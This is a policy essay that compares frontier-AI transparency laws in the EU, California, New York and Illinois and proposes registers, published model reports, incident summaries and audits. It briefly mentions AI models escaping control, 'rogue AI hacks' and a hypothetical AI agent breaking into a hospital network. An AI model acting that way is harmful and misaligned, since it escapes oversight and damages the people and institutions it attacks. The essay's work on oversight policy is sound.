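California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Measure 10.2 of the EU's Code requires publication only where "necessary", a condition that SB 53 does not include.

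The law covers a narrower range of harm than the EU's rules. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident in which a model helps with weapons, carries out an attack or crime autonomously, or escapes control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Discrimination and mass manipulation fall outside this definition.

Suppose the company in the imagined biological weapons test raised its limit from ten points to fifteen. If its published framework included the limit, California's SB 53 would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. In the EU, the AI Office would see the change, but the public might not. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the company's risk officer had warned that 200 attempts per group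 proved little, the state's attorney general could ask a court whether the company's statement that it was "within our limits" was misleading.

California's rules for reporting incidents are weaker than the EU's. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to OpenAI's hack. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack normally counts only if the harm is catastrophic. Signatories of the EU's Code must report any serious cyberattack within five days.

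The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian text but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. A new state office will publish a list of registered developers and can adopt rules that require further disclosure. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office had made its first full-time hire. By mid-November the office had opened registration and the attorney general had announced an enforcement unit, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

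Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, if necessary | Framework, and a report at each release | As in California | As in California, with the framework from 2028 |
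| Audit | Outside tests before release, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028, with a redacted report for the public |
| Incidents | 2 to 15 days to report; no public summary required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; yearly anonymous totals | 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger; yearly anonymous totals | 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | People with a work connection who report a breach, if a member state's law applies | Safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach | No rule in this law | Safety staff who report a breach |
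| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | As in New York |

The American penalties are tiny for the largest companies. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million every 13 minutes.

Whistleblower protection is harder to compare. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies. The law's special protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but it protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken the law. A safety researcher who thought the ten-point limit was reckless might therefore have a better case in California than in the EU, where they would need to point to a breach.

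*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. Those checks are still limited. SB 53 does not give any state body the power to demand access to a model and test it, as the AI Office can. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

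There is little evidence yet of how well these laws work. California's first yearly incident totals are due from January 2027, and New York's are due a year later. Congress could also override the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would displace state rules on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

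### Five changes the EU could make

Some changes need only a decision by the Commission, acting through its AI Office. A revised Code could make other changes, but only for companies that sign it.

| Proposal | Quickest route | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of systemic-risk models | AI Office decision | Article 52(6) already requires a list |
| Redacted Model Reports | Revised Code | Change to the Act |
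| Incident summaries | AI Office decision, within the limits of Article 78 | Change to the Act |
| External audits | Revised Code | Change to the Act |
| Annual report by the AI Office | AI Office decision | Change to the Act |

### A register of models

The EU's legislators asked for a public list in 2024, so this proposal has the strongest legal basis. New York's list will name only developers, but the EU list needs to name models because a company can have some models in the systemic-risk class and others outside it.

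A good register would also show when each model entered the class, and whether it qualified through the computing power used to train it or was designated by the Commission. The most useful entries would be for models above the threshold that the Commission accepts present no systemic risk. The Commission should name each of these models and give its reasons in a sentence or two, so that outsiders can challenge a bad decision, which they cannot do now.

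The register would cost very little, but it would miss any model whose provider failed to notify the Commission, unless somebody noticed the omission. When California reviews its definitions each year, it has to consider whether outsiders can verify which models those definitions cover. The Commission could apply the same test when it reviews the compute threshold.

### Redacted Model Reports

The experts who drafted the Code proposed in December 2024 that signatories publish their Model Reports or similar documents, but dropped the idea after providers objected. The case for it is stronger now, because SB 53 requires large developers to post part of the same information on their websites, where Europeans can read it too. Publishing Model Reports would add the company's argument for accepting the risk, which SB 53 does not expressly require in the release report.

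In the imagined test, the public version would give both scores, the number of attempts, the ten-point limit and the reasons for release. The company could black out the tasks and note that publishing them might help an attacker. SB 53 already requires developers to describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the original for five years.

The main danger of publication is that companies will write less candidly for the AI Office as well. It would be safer to publish only the parts on results and reasons, and keep the sample answers, architecture and safeguard details confidential. The AI Office should also check some of the public versions against the testers' original records.

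A provider that disliked a stricter Code could refuse to sign it, so only a change to the Act would bind every provider. In the meantime, the AI Office could achieve much of the aim by issuing guidance that publication is normally "necessary" for a provider's most capable models.

### Summaries of serious incidents

GovAI has criticised the EU's rules for not making developers share the lessons of incidents with the rest of the industry. The American states offer only a weak model for this, because their yearly incident totals will be anonymous. Someone who read "three incidents in 2027" could not tell which company was responsible, whether it reported on time or what it fixed. The states also exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws. The EU has no such blanket exemption, although a request for a report can take months.

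Publishing a named summary of each serious incident, once the company has fixed the weakness, would be more useful. The AI Office could do this without new legislation if it left out information that Article 78 keeps confidential. It would have to protect victims as well as trade secrets, since a hospital whose network an AI agent had broken into might not want other attackers to know how weak its defences were.

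California and New York let any member of the public report an incident to the state, which is one idea worth copying directly. Outside researchers found two of the four cases that became public in 2026, yet the EU's public complaint tool does not accept reports about model providers' duties. The AI Office could open a channel for incident reports without a change in the law.

### Yearly external audits

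An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. In the imagined case, an auditor would check whether the company ran its tests at the stage its Framework requires and whether the risk officer's warning reached the board. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with those in the DSA and describes a move from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

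A late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how to limit auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The published report describes any material failure to comply and how the auditor reached its conclusions.

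*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audit is seriously limited because it checks companies against their own standards. A company with a reckless risk limit could pass if it followed its own rules. State officials also receive only the redacted report that the public sees. The EU could do better, since the AI Office can demand the documents it needs to judge compliance.

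Audits could become as uneven as those under the DSA, and even fewer people are qualified to audit AI. A revised Code should therefore set out a common list of audit questions before it requires audits. It could build on Measure 8.1, which already mentions outside auditors "as appropriate". The AI Office could learn from Illinois before the Code is revised. From 2028, it could ask large developers for their full audit reports if it needed them to assess compliance with EU law.

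### An annual report by the AI Office

Under Article 35 of the DSA, national regulators and the Commission publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. From 2028, New York's office must also report each year on incidents and recommend any changes to the law. The AI Office has no such duty for models.

Its report could state how many Model Reports it received, how many it questioned, how many models it tested and how it responded to complaints and qualified alerts. It could also describe the mistakes that several companies made, without naming the companies.

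The counts could mislead, because staff who expect the Parliament to count their questions may send trivial ones. The report should therefore explain a few decisions in detail. If two people spent a month writing it, that would take about 0.5% of a 36-person unit's working time for the year. A first report in August 2027 would appear a year before the Commission has to evaluate the AI Office.

### Burden, security and withdrawal from the EU

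Requiring publication is among the lighter forms of regulation. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. This endorsement is some evidence that large developers can accept the approach, though a large company may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

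Audits cost more. Ten auditors who each charge €2,000 a day for 60 days would cost €1.2 million. That is 0.003% of turnover for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, but 0.6% for one with €200 million. The EU could exempt smaller companies from the yearly audit, as Illinois does, and still require them to publish their main test results. The EU could also accept a document written for California that contained everything the EU required, so that companies would not have to write the same report twice.

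Security is a better objection, and redaction does not fully answer it, because an attacker can combine published details that may each be harmless alone. If one report shows that a model's score on a type of task fell after the company added a filter, and a later report shows that the company removed the filter for some customers, an attacker would know to target those customers' accounts. Providers should therefore be the first to check each new report against earlier ones, but the AI Office would need staff who can judge whether a claimed danger is real or an excuse to withhold information.

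Companies might also keep their best models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-capable Llama models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. A provider with €8 billion in European sales is unlikely to give those up to avoid publishing a redacted report. The threat is more credible from a company that gives its model away and earns little in Europe, or from one that could release its model there a few months late.

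Withdrawal would hurt European users and businesses without removing all of the danger. A terrorist outside the EU could still use the model to plan an attack on a European city, and the AI Office would have lost much of its power over the provider. The risk of withdrawal is a good reason to introduce the least burdensome changes first and give notice of the rest. The register and the annual report require almost nothing from providers, so that risk is not a good reason to leave them out.

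### Would anybody read it?

Most people will never open a Model Report, and those who do may misunderstand it. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people about their website of safety ratings and got mixed answers on whether an overall score is enough to call a company safe. A 200-page technical document would serve these people worse than the website, which was designed for ordinary readers.

But a report can be useful even if only a few capable people read it, and their work is easier if companies publish comparable figures in a machine-readable format. The late draft of the Illinois law requires this for the summaries at release, so that outsiders can verify claims about models. The AI Office could provide a similar template with compulsory fields for the company's limit, the result, the margin of error, the number of attempts and the name of the tester. Researchers could then quickly compare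 every provider's biological risk tests and see whether any provider had omitted the margin of error.
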